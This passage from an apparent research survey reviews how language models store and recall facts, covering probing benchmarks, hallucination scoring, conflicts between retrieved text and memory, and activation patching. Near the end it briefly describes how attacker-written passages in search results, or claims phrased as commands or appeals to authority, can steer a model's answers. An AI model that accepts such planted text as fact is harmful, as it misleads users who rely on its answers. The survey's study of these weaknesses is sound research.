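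Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so that BERT was given only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its predictions still correlated above 0.6 with the one it produced when given the subject. This also cast doubt on efforts to find better wordings for LAMA. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" gave 11.0 percent right answers and "x was born in y" gave 40.3 percent. The second sentence states the wrong relation, but the places predicted from it happen to match the most common answers in the test.

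Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found the same problem in wordings that a program learns. Their own method replaces the words around the blank with lists of numbers, then adjusts the numbers on 800 training facts per relation until BERT answers correctly as often as possible. None of the training facts were in LAMA, but the score of a smaller BERT on LAMA still rose from 31.1 percent with handwritten sentences to 48.6 percent.

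The learned prompts could use patterns in their training facts, so their results do not prove that BERT knew far more than the handwritten sentences had shown. Learning where Dante was born should not help with anyone else's birthplace, but some facts do help predict others. A simple word-counting program that learned from the same training facts, and from no other text, got 24.6 percent of LAMA right. It had apparently learned that organizations with "football" in their names belong to FIFA and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Zhong and colleagues also found prompts that drew some correct "facts" from a network with random weights, which had stored no facts.

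T5 had also trained on questions from the same collections as its tests. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about 30 percent of the test questions in those three collections had a near-duplicate among the training questions. Systems did far worse on test questions without a near-duplicate. T5 could therefore have answered a question correctly because it had trained on a similar one, rather than because of anything it had learned in pre-training.

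### How much knowledge was left

The experiments behind these objections also give evidence that BERT had stored some facts. On Cao and colleagues' balanced test, BERT was right 16.5 percent of the time, while always giving the same answer for each relation would be right about 1.7 percent of the time. Some of that difference may come from names that hint at the answer, such as BMW's. Zhong and colleagues tried to remove such cases by setting aside every LAMA fact that they could predict from the training facts alone. On the remaining 23,493 facts, BERT scored 24.3 percent with handwritten sentences and 33.0 percent with learned ones. Zhong and colleagues noted that a better program might predict some of these facts too.

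The trouble with "not" also depended on training. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It correctly filled in about 90 percent of the blanks in sentences it had seen and about 20 percent in new ones. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. This shows that the network could learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, although classifying sentences is easier than filling in blanks.

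The scores of larger models were harder to attribute to practice on the test collections. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for T5 with its extra pre-training. GPT-3 was given a few example questions in its input but no further training on the collection. Its pre-training text may have included some of the quiz questions, but that is unlikely to explain most of its score. Models did store facts, though fewer than the first tests suggested.

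### Facts a model can repeat but not use

A model can answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still be unable to use the fact in any other way. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) showed this with invented facts, such as that the capital of a country called Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. A model may learn from the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" that Copperton is the capital, or it may learn only that "Copperton" is a likely word after "capital" and "Andoria".

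The researchers wrote two training texts about the same facts. One stated each fact plainly, in ten different wordings. The other stated each fact indirectly. For example, it gave each of three cities a color and then stated that the capital of Andoria has the color red. In the indirect text, "Andoria" appears equally often with all three cities, so a model cannot learn the capital just from which words occur together.

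One way to tell the two kinds of learning apart is the ratio

p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

If a model has only linked the words, "not" makes no difference and the ratio is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues found ratios near 1 after training on the plain text and clearly higher ones after training on the indirect text. They then tested what the models could do with the facts, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

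| Task | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, indirect | Gemma 7B, plain | Gemma 7B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Question asked in reverse | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Combining two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Most closed-book tests consist of direct questions, and the models trained on plain statements would have scored perfectly on such a test. Using a larger model did not help either. After training on the plain text, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 42.5 percent on multiple-choice questions and 35.0 percent on questions that required combining two facts.

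The indirect text takes some reasoning to understand, so some of the improvement may come from practice at reasoning rather than from better memory of the facts. The results also come from brief training on a small set of made-up facts. Pre-training text presents a well-known fact in many more ways, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this variety may be why models can use such facts.

### Skipping the middle step

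Models can also take shortcuts on questions that combine two remembered facts. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many texts, so a model can link them without using the year. It can also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

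In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had already looked for the middle step inside models. With prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they found strong evidence that models identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then use this to find his mother. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out shortcuts by searching 4.8 billion documents and keeping only questions whose first name and final answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions that a model could answer with the name or the middle step missing.

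From the remaining questions, the researchers selected those for which a model knew each of the two facts separately, then measured how often it could combine them without writing down the middle step. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 7.6 percent of cases, compared with 92.8 percent when it could write out its reasoning first. On a similar set of questions without the precautions against shortcuts, the models' average success rate without written reasoning was about three times as high, so shortcuts can make this ability look much better than it is.

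The figure of 7.6 percent mostly reflects recall through years rather than two-step recall in general, because about 96 percent of the 7,232 questions go through a year, most often by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born. GPT-4o combined the facts in 5.7 percent of cases that go through a year and 84.5 percent of cases that go through a country, for example from a university to its country's national anthem. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

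Models can learn to take both steps without the shortcut. OLMo is an open model whose entire training text is available, so the researchers could check that the first name and the answer never appeared together in that text. They found 13 questions that OLMo answered correctly at some point in its training. For 12 of them, it learned the two single facts before the combination.

In an older test of facts about celebrities, for 85 percent of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document of a single public training collection. This does not prove that a model used the connection as a shortcut, but a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that it worked through the middle step.

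### Why models recall rare facts less well

A model stores a fact only weakly in its weights if the training text rarely mentions it, and more frequent associations can override it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names occur together so often. Petroni and colleagues found a related pattern in BERT, which did better on facts whose answer was a frequent word in its training text. The frequency of the subject made no such difference, so a model is more likely to be right about an obscure person if the answer is a famous city.

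Mallen and colleagues (2023) found, as did *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, that models do worse on rarer facts. On their PopQA test, accuracy depends on how common the subject of the question is. But Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, point out that such studies use different questions for famous and obscure subjects, so the questions about obscure subjects may be harder.

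The researchers therefore wrote 283,455 multiple-choice questions that each apply to two things of the same kind, one well known and one obscure, such as two universities. Given a few examples, Llama 3 8B answered 75.6 percent correctly for the well-known subjects and 61.0 percent for the obscure ones. GPT-4o, without examples, scored 93.9 and 85.8 percent. Since the question is the same for both subjects, its wording cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers judged how well known something is by its number of links in a database rather than by how often it appears in training text.

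Multiple-choice questions also let a model guess, which inflates its score on obscure subjects. When Zong and colleagues also accounted for Llama 3 8B's uncertainty about the right answer, the gap grew from 14.6 to 21.5 points.

### Wrong answers and declined ones

A model that has not learned a fact can say so or make up an answer. Most of the tests so far treat the two alike, since they count only right answers. LAMA did not even allow a model to decline, as Kassner and Schütze pointed out. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and scores wrong answers separately. It uses three measures:

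accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong.

The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview show why all three measures are useful. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the model answered 54 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. It therefore gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 40 percent of all questions. Its net score was only 13, which was still the best result at the time. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

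Scores have improved much since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score was 46, and the difference means that it answered about 22 percent wrongly. It declined or gave a partly right answer to only about 10 percent, so its hallucination rate was about 69 percent.

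Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but less than a quarter as many false ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but it was not among the top three for net score, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 48 percent.

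These scores do not seem to come from memorized test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between the two groups was only 0.2 points. The test has 3,000 questions in total, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They are meant to be difficult, so the error rates would be too high for everyday questions.

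Training helps explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In pre-training, the words "was born in" almost always come before a place or a date and hardly ever before an admission of ignorance, so the model learns to produce something that fits, whether or not it has learned the fact. Later training often uses rewards and strengthens whatever behavior earns more, so rewarding only right answers encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know".

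A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. At 20 percent, that is −0.6, so the model does better by declining, which scores 0. Answering is better than declining only if p is above 50 percent. The net score in *AA-Omniscience* follows this rule, but ranking models by accuracy still gives an advantage to one that always guesses.

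Such a penalty works well only if a model's uncertainty is related to its mistakes, and to a degree it is. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT was more often right when it gave its answer a high probability, and GPT-4o expressed more uncertainty about the obscure subjects in *COMPARISONQA*. But Kassner and Schütze found no single probability threshold that separated BERT's valid answers from its invalid ones.

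Two models can know the same amount but differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On a test described in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave correct descriptions for 38.8 percent of the subjects. Llama gave false descriptions for 30.0 percent and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false descriptions for 58.7 percent and declined almost none. Declining also has a drawback, because it can leave many questions unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused about half of the questions on the same test.

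The wording of a question can also keep a model from declining. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about made-up terms and names. The main models in the study wrongly treated one as real in 16.2 percent of cases when asked whether it existed, and made up an answer in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The models must often have had enough information to reject the term but described it anyway because the wording implied that it existed. The models that declined most often here also tended to decline questions about real things, so some of their success came from general caution.

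Models can have more trouble with obscure real subjects than with invented ones. In *HalluHard* (2026), models were more likely to decline questions about made-up works of art and research than about little-known real ones. A model may have seen an obscure name often enough to treat it as real, but not often enough to learn the facts about it.

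## What models do when the text contradicts their memory, 2021 to 2026

A closed-book test does not show whether a model still answers from memory when it is given a text. To find out, researchers use texts that contradict the model's memory, like the edited passage about the Tessel Bridge. They call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict, and they have created many thousands of them since 2021.

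### Germany becomes Taiwan

Several later studies build on a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). In one example, the question asks who the United States fought in World War I, and the passage says the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again. A model that relied on the passage would answer "Taiwan", but the model they tested still answered "Germany".

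Longpre and colleagues used a program to make such changes in bulk. It picked out questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the same collection. They trained T5 on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They then gave the model each question with the original passage and with the altered one, and kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original.

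An answer to an altered passage can be the original answer, the substitute or something else. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

p_o / (p_o + p_s).

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) quotes one of the results for Natural Questions, in which 17 percent of the answers were the original and 47 percent were the substitute. The ratio is therefore 17 / (17 + 47), or 27 percent. It leaves out the other 36 percent of answers, which matched neither, so it does not show that the model used the passage in the remaining 73 percent of cases. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that matched neither and found that the model had made up nearly half of them. In one case, the passage had been altered to say that "El Pollo Loco", Spanish for "The Crazy Chicken", means "Chile", and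 the model answered "the oiled bird".

T5 trained on Natural Questions went back to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, depending on the set of test questions, while T5 trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75 percent. The rates were highest for questions that the model had trained on or that resembled them. Much of the "memory" in this experiment therefore consisted of answers T5 had learned while training on the same dataset. Larger models also relied on memory more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the rate rose from under 15 percent for a T5 with 60 million parameters to 50 percent or more for one with 11 billion.

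### How training sets the balance

A search program supplied T5's training passages, which did not always contain the answer. When the answer was missing, T5 could get the question right only by answering without the passage. Longpre and colleagues tested whether this affected memorization by training T5 on passages from further down the search results. The memorization ratio was higher when fewer passages contained the answer.

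As a remedy, they then added altered passages to the training set, with the substitute as the correct answer. The additions were a quarter the size of the original set. The table gives the memorization ratio and the exact-match accuracy on unaltered passages before and after the change, in percent.

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
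| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new, familiar answers | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, which this model had not trained on. It fell by 6 points on the questions used in training, presumably because recalled answers had helped there. The new training may also have reduced cases in which the model misremembers or invents an answer. The ratio leaves these out because it counts only correctly recalled answers, which could explain why accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7.1 points even though their ratio was only 1.5 percent to begin with.

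Chen and colleagues objected that testing with a single passage was unrealistic, because most search-based systems give the model many passages. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can read 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in all of them. When they trained the system with one passage per question, the memorization ratio was 14.1 percent on Natural Questions and 34.8 percent on TriviaQA. With 100 passages, it was 3.6 and 8.5 percent.

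The difference came mainly from training, not from the number of passages shown at test time. A system trained with 100 passages but tested with one still had ratios of only 1.5 and 13.3 percent. On Natural Questions, the answer appeared in a single passage 48.5 percent of the time and in at least one of 100 passages 88.7 percent of the time. This fits what Longpre and colleagues found with poor search results: a model learns to rely on text when it usually contains the answer.

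Memory played a larger part when the passages disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the system then gave the original answer in 52 percent of cases and the substitute in 25 percent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59 and 15 percent. They concluded that the system used its memory to break ties. The preference for the original answer shrank when the researchers replaced the random names and dates with more realistic substitutes, so the random substitutes probably caused some of it.

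A low memorization ratio does not prove that a model understood the text. In one example, the question is when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and a passage includes the words "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East". Chen and colleagues changed sentences like this one to "did not win" or "will win", so they no longer supported the answer. Even when they changed every sentence containing the answer, the system with 100 passages still gave the old answer in 71 percent of cases after edits like "did not win" and in 87 percent after edits like "will win". The system could have produced these answers from memory, but it had seldom done so when the date itself was different. More likely, it took a date from a sentence that seemed relevant, and the verb had little effect on its choice.

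### Passages that make sense

Chen and colleagues had changed the number of passages. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the altered text was of poor quality. If a program replaces "Washington, D.C." with "London", the passage may say that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The rest of the sentence still describes Washington, so a careful reader would doubt it too.

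They therefore had ChatGPT write whole new passages in support of false answers. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website. The researchers first asked each model the question without any text and had it explain its answer. They kept a question only if the model repeated its answer after seeing its own explanation, and if another program confirmed that the explanation supported that answer and the new passage supported the false one. This procedure is stricter than the 2021 one because it establishes that the model had an answer in memory before any text contradicted it.

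The models tended to keep their own answers when names were replaced, as in the earlier study, but usually switched when given the newly written passages. Xie and colleagues also mixed passages for and against the remembered answer. The table gives the memorization ratio, in percent, on questions from PopQA.

| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
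| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The term fits GPT-4, which chose the remembered answer half the time even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. It fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT chose the false answer slightly more often when one passage supported each answer.

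The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3 percent when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8 percent when it came last. Its memory was the same in both cases, so a single ratio can't measure how firmly a model sticks to what it has learned.

### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a text corrects a model least well on facts that change over time. This would be a serious problem, because people often give a model a text when the facts have changed since its training. The paper suggests that pre-training text from different years gives different answers to the same question, so a model may store several competing answers, and a new text has to override all of them.

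One study compared 2,500 fixed facts with 2,495 changeable ones, using the number of times a fact had been edited in Wikidata to estimate how changeable it was. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage, once unaltered and once with the answer replaced by a similar but false one. Llama 2 switched to the answer in the passage in 78 percent of cases for fixed facts and 61 percent for changeable ones. The figures were 71 and 52 percent for Mistral, and 61 and 45 percent for Qwen2.

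The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Without a passage, the models gave the false answers a lower probability when the fact was changeable, which suggests that a passage had to shift the probabilities further. But if several stored answers compete, a model's answers should also vary more without a passage, and for Llama 2 this variation was unrelated to the effect of the passage. The number of edits correlated only modestly with that effect (−0.27). Llama 2 also seldom repeated the answer it had given without the passage, doing so in 6 percent of cases for fixed facts and 9 percent for changeable ones. Most of the difference between the two kinds of fact therefore came from answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's earlier answer.

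Another study from 2024, *MuLan* by Fierro and colleagues, found the opposite, that a text corrects changeable facts more easily. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies, confirmed both results and applied each study's method to the other's facts. On the facts from *MuLan*, Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 80 percent of cases for changeable facts and 70 percent for fixed ones. The two studies had defined change differently. *MuLan* selected kinds of facts that change over time, while *DYNAMICQA* counted edits, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts had only one more edit than the fixed ones. That edit may just be a correction, and some of *DYNAMICQA*'s questions, such as who directed a film, concern facts that hardly ever change.

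Dey and colleagues consider the question open. When they ran the *MuLan* test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changeable facts were easier to correct in the middle-sized model, with almost no difference in the other two. In a separate test of 450 facts, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that the number of edits did not help predict whether five recent models followed a text after controlling for the subject's popularity. Most of those facts were stable, so the result is weak evidence about facts that change.

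### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how far such findings extend, using 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. They kept the conflict as short as possible, with a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The table gives the average share of answers given from memory and the correlation of that share with model size, where 1 would mean the share always rises with size.

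| Kind of fact | Remembered answers (%) | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58 | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30 | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 22 | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18 | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7 | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 7 | 0.81 |

The figures for books and companies may be low because the models had not memorized the answers, rather than because they follow the text more closely on those questions. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without a false statement. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book, so they had no remembered answers for the text to contradict. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered 85 percent or more of the questions correctly, so the false statements did contradict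 what they had memorized.

This check also casts doubt on some earlier numbers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues kept questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original passage, but the model could have taken those answers from the passage without having them in memory. The very low ratio on unfamiliar answers may therefore partly reflect facts that T5 had never learned. The effect of size may also partly reflect knowledge, because larger models know more. In the new study, the correlation with size was weakest for capitals and languages, which even fairly small models knew, but it was still positive, so knowledge alone probably does not explain the effect.

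Post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On average across the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral 3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the version trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5.0 points in the version trained to reason.

A longer passage supporting the false statement had a more uniform effect, consistent with Xie and colleagues' findings. Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models give the false answer more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). In the Pythia models with more than a billion parameters, however, unrelated text often had a similar effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of false answers from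 Pythia 2.8B rose from 29 to 93 percent. The same text lowered the share in several Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, by as much as 39 points. An increase after a coherent passage is therefore not always due to the passage's content.

The wording of the prompt mattered most. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0 percent of cases with the question-and-answer format above and in 95 percent when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording, but its results for all 31 models include this 95-point difference. GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points. The sensitivity is partly reasonable, since "of course" suggests that the speaker wants the generally known answer. But it means that a test with one wording cannot establish how much a model relies on memory. The researchers also note that the parts of a model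 that favor memory or the text, called attention heads, can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

In the same study, 17 of the 31 models gave the remembered answer clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot, but Qwen3-14B showed no such pattern. Wording may also explain this apparent exception. With the question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer in less than 3 percent of cases for every group of countries, which left hardly any room for a difference.

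Some small models took their answer from the text even when the text denied it, like the football system that ignored "did not win". Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London" and measured which of the two cities the model gave the higher probability. Pythia 160M, the smallest model, chose London in 97 percent of cases, about as often as without the "not". In Pythia 12B, adding "not" reduced the share from 51 to 9 percent.

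All these models received text without the chat format that assistants normally use and had to answer within ten tokens. This kept the comparison fair but disadvantaged models trained to reason at length.

### Recent assistants

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested commercial assistants in 2026 by placing a single false sentence before the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer in 99.1 percent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6 percent. Unlike the 2021 passages with replaced names, an isolated sentence has no other details that could reveal that it is false.

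The models switched less often if they had answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then accepted the false sentence in 85.1 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0 percent. This version's prompt also warned that a new source disagreed, which may explain some of the drop. Under these conditions, all five models in the study kept their answer more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6 percent of the false sentences about obscure subjects and 53.8 percent of those about famous ones.

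Instructions in the prompt had a larger effect. Models told to answer only from the document followed the false sentence nearly every time. They still followed it in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Newer assistants have since replaced these models and may behave differently.

How a user phrases a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 3,462 false claims, each phrased in 19 ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive forms, along with appeals to authority and a tone suited to small children. Models were harder to persuade when the claim was attributed to a relative ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") or hedged with "might be". It is reasonable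 to give a brother's opinion less weight than a reference work, but not to believe a claim because it is phrased as a command.

Du and colleagues found that larger models followed such claims less than smaller ones, which agrees with the 2021 results and those for the 31 models. Models trained to follow instructions also followed the claims less than raw models did. Ministral 3 showed the same pattern, but Qwen3 showed the opposite in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, so the effect of instruction training seems to depend on the models and prompts.

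### How often real texts conflict with memory

Nearly all of these conflicts are artificial. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that tests with artificial conflicts exaggerate features that are rare in real search results, including knowledge conflicts. To build a test called DRUID, they took 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites, searched the web for evidence on each, and paid people to judge whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither clearly.

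Their own measurements do not support the word "rare". They asked Llama 3.1 8B, without giving it any evidence, whether each claim was true, and compared its answer with the passage. The model disagreed with 58 percent of the DRUID passages that supported a claim. The figure was 97 percent for CounterFact, an artificial test made of short false statements, and 71 percent for the refuting passages in the test by Xie and colleagues.

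The overall rate in real searches is probably much lower. Half of the passages in DRUID took no clear position or lacked the necessary information, and a passage that takes no position cannot contradict a model's memory. Fact-checkers also choose disputed claims, on which a model is more likely to be wrong than on ordinary questions. In many real searches, passages that do not settle the question may be a more pressing problem than passages that contradict the model's memory.

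The stronger part of the objection is that models behaved differently on DRUID than in the artificial tests. In the artificial tests, a passage that refuted a claim often made the model less likely to reject the claim. This seldom happened on DRUID, but supporting passages also had less effect there. No single feature of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted well whether a model would use it. Passages from fact-checking articles had more influence than others, possibly because they address the claim directly. Hagström and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, but their results are a good reason not to apply percentages from artificial conflicts directly to a search product.

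### Which source should win

The best argument for following the text is that it may be newer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Argentina's men are the football world champions. This was true until Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, and the model has no information about that match unless a text provides it. Other texts contain facts that were never in the training data, such as the notice period in a private contract, where memory can only supply what is usual in other contracts. A user can also check an answer against a passage but not against a model's weights. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues offer some direct support, since T5 became more accurate on unfamiliar questions after training on passages that contradicted its memory.

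The best argument for answering from memory is that the text may be false. If a model always follows what it reads, anyone who can get a page into its search results can choose its answer. ChatGPT wrote the passage about Néma in a moment, and Xie and colleagues warn that a search tool controlled by an attacker could supply any number of such passages. For a well-known fact, a model's memory draws on many documents, and a single page should not outweigh them. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 already had some protection against false text by accident. When they replaced a date or number with something of the wrong type, such as a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. An attacker could get around this protection by replacing a date with another date.

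These arguments are hard to reconcile because new facts and false ones can look alike. "Spain are the world champions" and "London is the capital of Poland" both contradict what a model has learned. Telling them apart would require taking into account how often such a fact changes, how well known it is, when the text was written and whether independent sources agree. Since world champions change every few years and capitals hardly ever do, it would make sense to require little evidence for a new champion and a great deal for a new capital. In some conditions, recent assistants do hold on to famous facts more than to obscure ones, but they readily accept almost any isolated sentence, which suggests that these factors have only a small effect on their answers.

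Instead of choosing one answer, a model can tell the user that the sources disagree, but it must first detect the conflict. Chen and colleagues found that their system's confidence was a poor sign of conflict, since it fell in only about half of the cases on Natural Questions when some passages contradicted the right answer. They then trained a separate program to detect conflicts so that the system could decline to answer. After training on passages with random substitutes, the program scored 98.6 percent on new conflicts of the same kind, but only 13.6 percent on conflicts that arose because a real question had more than one valid answer.

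## How recall and reading work inside the model, 2022 to 2026

A model's answer shows whether it came from the text or from memory only when the two disagree. Since 2022, researchers have therefore studied what happens inside models to find out whether recalling a fact involves different computation from reading it in the text.

A model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48. Each layer adds two things to each vector:

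new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called a feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately, so only attention can move information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

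### Tracing one fact through the layers

The main tool is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two versions of an input, copies some internal values from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". In the first run, they left the sentence alone and recorded every vector. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time putting back the original vector of one token at one layer. The effect of that vector is

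p("Seattle" | noise, one vector restored) − p("Seattle" | noise).

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 without noise and 0.1 with it. If restoring one vector raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.4, and that vector carried much of the information needed to predict "Seattle".

Across 1,000 factual sentences, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2's answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name regained 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

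To test this, Meng and colleagues worked out how to change the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for the original. A single layer can therefore supply a fact. It is less certain that the edited layer had stored the old fact, since they suspect that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

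Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the later steps of recall. They studied GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They blocked attention between chosen tokens instead of restoring vectors. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent and had its main effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

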